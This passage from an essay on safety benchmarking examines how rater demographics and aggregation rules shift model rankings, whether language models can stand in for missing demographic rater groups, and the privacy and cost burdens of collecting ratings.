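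When raters belong to more than two groups, there is no single flip weight, so the evaluator can instead publish the gap between two models within each group. If the gaps don't all favour the same model, the evaluator can also report how far the group weights would have to move from those of the target population before the order changes. A robust lottery similarly limits how far the mix of voters can shift.

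A benchmark that uses software judges can apply the same steps to them. MLCommons could recompute the AILuminate ranking under the other combination rules it considered and publish each model's range of ranks, without revealing which rule it uses. This would test only the rule. To test the human labels behind the judges, MLCommons would need several groups of people to rate a sample of each model's replies.

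At *TukaBench*'s price of $0.20 per label, having 20 raters from each of two groups judge 1,000 outputs from each of 12 models would cost $96,000. With 30 groups, it would cost $1.44 million, not counting recruitment and any specialist pay. Benchmark developers may therefore be tempted to have a language model imitate the missing groups.

### Can language models stand in for missing raters?

Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) present Demo-SafetyBench, a benchmark that uses no human raters, in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* They took prompts from DICES, sorted them into 14 safety domains and added synthetic prompts where a domain had few. Three language models then rated each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) in the context of a demographic profile, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25. The paper reports a low "demographic sensitivity"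 of 0.12 and a high reliability of 0.87, and concludes that such evaluation can be "scalable and demographically robust".

Both figures are for GPT-4o, the steadiest of the three models. The reliability figure is the share of the variance in scores that lies between safety domains instead of within them. A model that scored every hate-speech prompt 0.9 and every financial-crime prompt 0.3 would get a reliability of 1, even if no human group agreed with its scores.

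The sensitivity figure is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about it. For GPT-4o, the text gives 0.092 and a table gives 0.119. The formula averages the squared differences between each group's mean score and the overall mean. GPT-4o's largest published gap is between the age groups, which average 0.36 and 0.46, and the formula gives about 0.0025 for that gap, far below both reported figures.

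Another measure in the same paper, the share of prompts that a model scores above 0.5 for each group, suggests that the profiles mattered a good deal. The largest difference between groups was 23 percentage points for GPT-4o and 34 for LLaMA-2-7B. A gap that large between real groups could easily affect a safety ranking, though these are ratings of prompts, not of different models' outputs.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) directly tested whether simulated groups resemble real ones in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They gave 23 open-weight models texts that people had rated on a five-point scale for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. For each text, they compared a real group's ratings with the probabilities a model assigned to the five possible ratings, first without a profile in the prompt and then with the group's profile.

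The match score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much probability one would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Without a profile, every model tuned to follow instructions, as most chatbots are, matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from the real answers. For Black women, the match on offensiveness fell by 0.087.

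The models' ratings seem to reflect stereotypes about who takes offence. The table below shows how far real groups' offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the average annotator's, and how far each profile shifted the tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian annotators | −0.003 | +0.010 |
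| White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but models given a woman's profile rated texts as clearly more offensive. Larger models were no better at adjusting to a profile. Models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group's ratings when given its profile, but their ratings matched much less closely to begin with.

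A simulated group can also be too uniform. Of four women who rated a comment about laws on women's bodies, two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive answer. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four people are too few to show what women in general think of the comment, but ratings from a panel of women simulated this way would not show that anyone objected.

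The study is limited as evidence about harm. It covers three English tasks with about six human ratings per text, and it leaves out the DICES safety ratings because they use a different scale. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) does use those ratings, comparing the share of 112 raters who called each DICES-350 conversation unsafe with ratings from five language models.

| Rater | Correlation with the average of the 112 raters |
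|---|---|
| Median individual rater | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 (safe/unsafe verdicts) | 0.59 |
| Average of three random raters | 0.72 |

GPT-4 predicted the overall average rating better than a typical person did, but not as well as three people together. It failed to predict how groups differ, which it would need to do to replace a missing group. When Movva and colleagues asked it which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latine raters. These are old models, and a current one might do better, but an evaluator would have to check it against people from the relevant groups before relying on it.

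### Why simulated agreement proves little

Giving one language model 30 rater profiles doesn't produce 30 independent raters, because the same model rates the same output each time and only a line or two of the prompt changes. If the profile has no effect on the ratings, all 30 simulated groups will agree perfectly and the ranking will look stable. If the profile leads to stereotyped ratings, the groups will disagree where real people might agree.

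The first case can be misleading, as an example with the invented models shows. Suppose an evaluator recruits only group 1 and uses a language model to stand in for group 2. If the stand-in's answers match group 1's regardless of the profile it is given, it objects to Alder's contested outputs 30% of the time, whereas the real group 2 would object 80% of the time. Alder then scores 7% and Birch 8% at every weight, so the evaluator reports that their order never flips, although with real people in both groups it flips at a weight of 20%.

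Using several language models doesn't remove the problem, since they may have learned from similar text and share blind spots. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting is no substitute for recruiting annotators from the groups of interest. Simulated raters can still help test the software for a sensitivity analysis or estimate how many ratings the analysis will need, because neither use treats their answers as evidence about people.

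### The costs of collecting and publishing ratings

Publishing individual ratings can expose the people who gave them. *Same Model, Different Weakness* had nine raters in each of two language groups. In each group, one rater was the only woman aged 18 to 34, another the only man aged 35 to 44, and another the only man aged 45 or over. A colleague who knew that one of these people had taken part could find their row in a published table and read their verdicts on, say, jokes about religion. Replacing names with random identifiers wouldn't prevent this if the table still listed age and gender.

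Merging small groups protects their members, but it also removes the comparison the ratings were meant to allow. As a compromise, a benchmark could publish the votes with random identifiers and share the demographics only with approved researchers, who could check the flip weights. Maple and colleagues already handle attack details this way, withholding the prompts and code but keeping the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The drawback is that the benchmark's makers may decide who counts as trusted.

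Collecting more ratings also exposes more people to harmful text. A rater who judges every output of the three invented models reads 3,000 replies, including 480 that at least some people find unsafe. Splitting the replies among more raters means that each person reads fewer unsafe ones, but more people read some.

An evaluator could use software to remove the apparently harmless replies first. This would save money, but raters would still have to read the harmful replies, and the filter could remove some of the replies that people would object to. In DICES-350, GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, often because the chatbot had given seemingly innocuous medical, legal or personal advice. Having people rate a random sample of the passed replies would show how many objections the filter misses. There is little reason to recruit a varied public panel for material such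 as the sexual abuse of children, where the verdict is the same under nearly any policy.

Readers may also treat the demographic labels in results by group as explanations. If Black raters find a model less safe than White raters do, the cause might be their experience of online abuse, where they live, their politics, or the particular people who signed up. Movva and colleagues correlated each DICES rater's verdicts with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender. Knowing a rater's group therefore often did little to help predict how closely that person would match GPT-4.

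Weighting by group doesn't require knowing why the groups' answers differ. Asking raters about their past experience of online harm could help explain the difference, but each extra question makes the raters easier to identify.

A sensitivity analysis also gives developers more results to choose from. Alder's developer could advertise the result from a majority vote among chatbot users, which gives Alder half of Birch's harmfulness rate. Birch's developer could advertise the result from the mean rule for the same users, which puts Birch ahead. Both claims would be accurate, but a buyer who saw only one would be misled.

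Fixing the main rule in advance prevents this if the evaluator also fixes the list of alternative rules. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants a stable ranking can drop the rule that disturbs it, and a developer who dislikes its model's rank can add far-fetched rules until every model's rank ranges from first to last. If the evaluator also gave a short reason for including or rejecting each rule before seeing the results, readers could judge the list.

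An aggregation rule fixed in advance may still turn out to be bad. Evaluators can change it in the next version of the benchmark and score the same ratings under both rules, so that readers can tell whether a model rose in the ranking because its outputs improved or because the rule changed.
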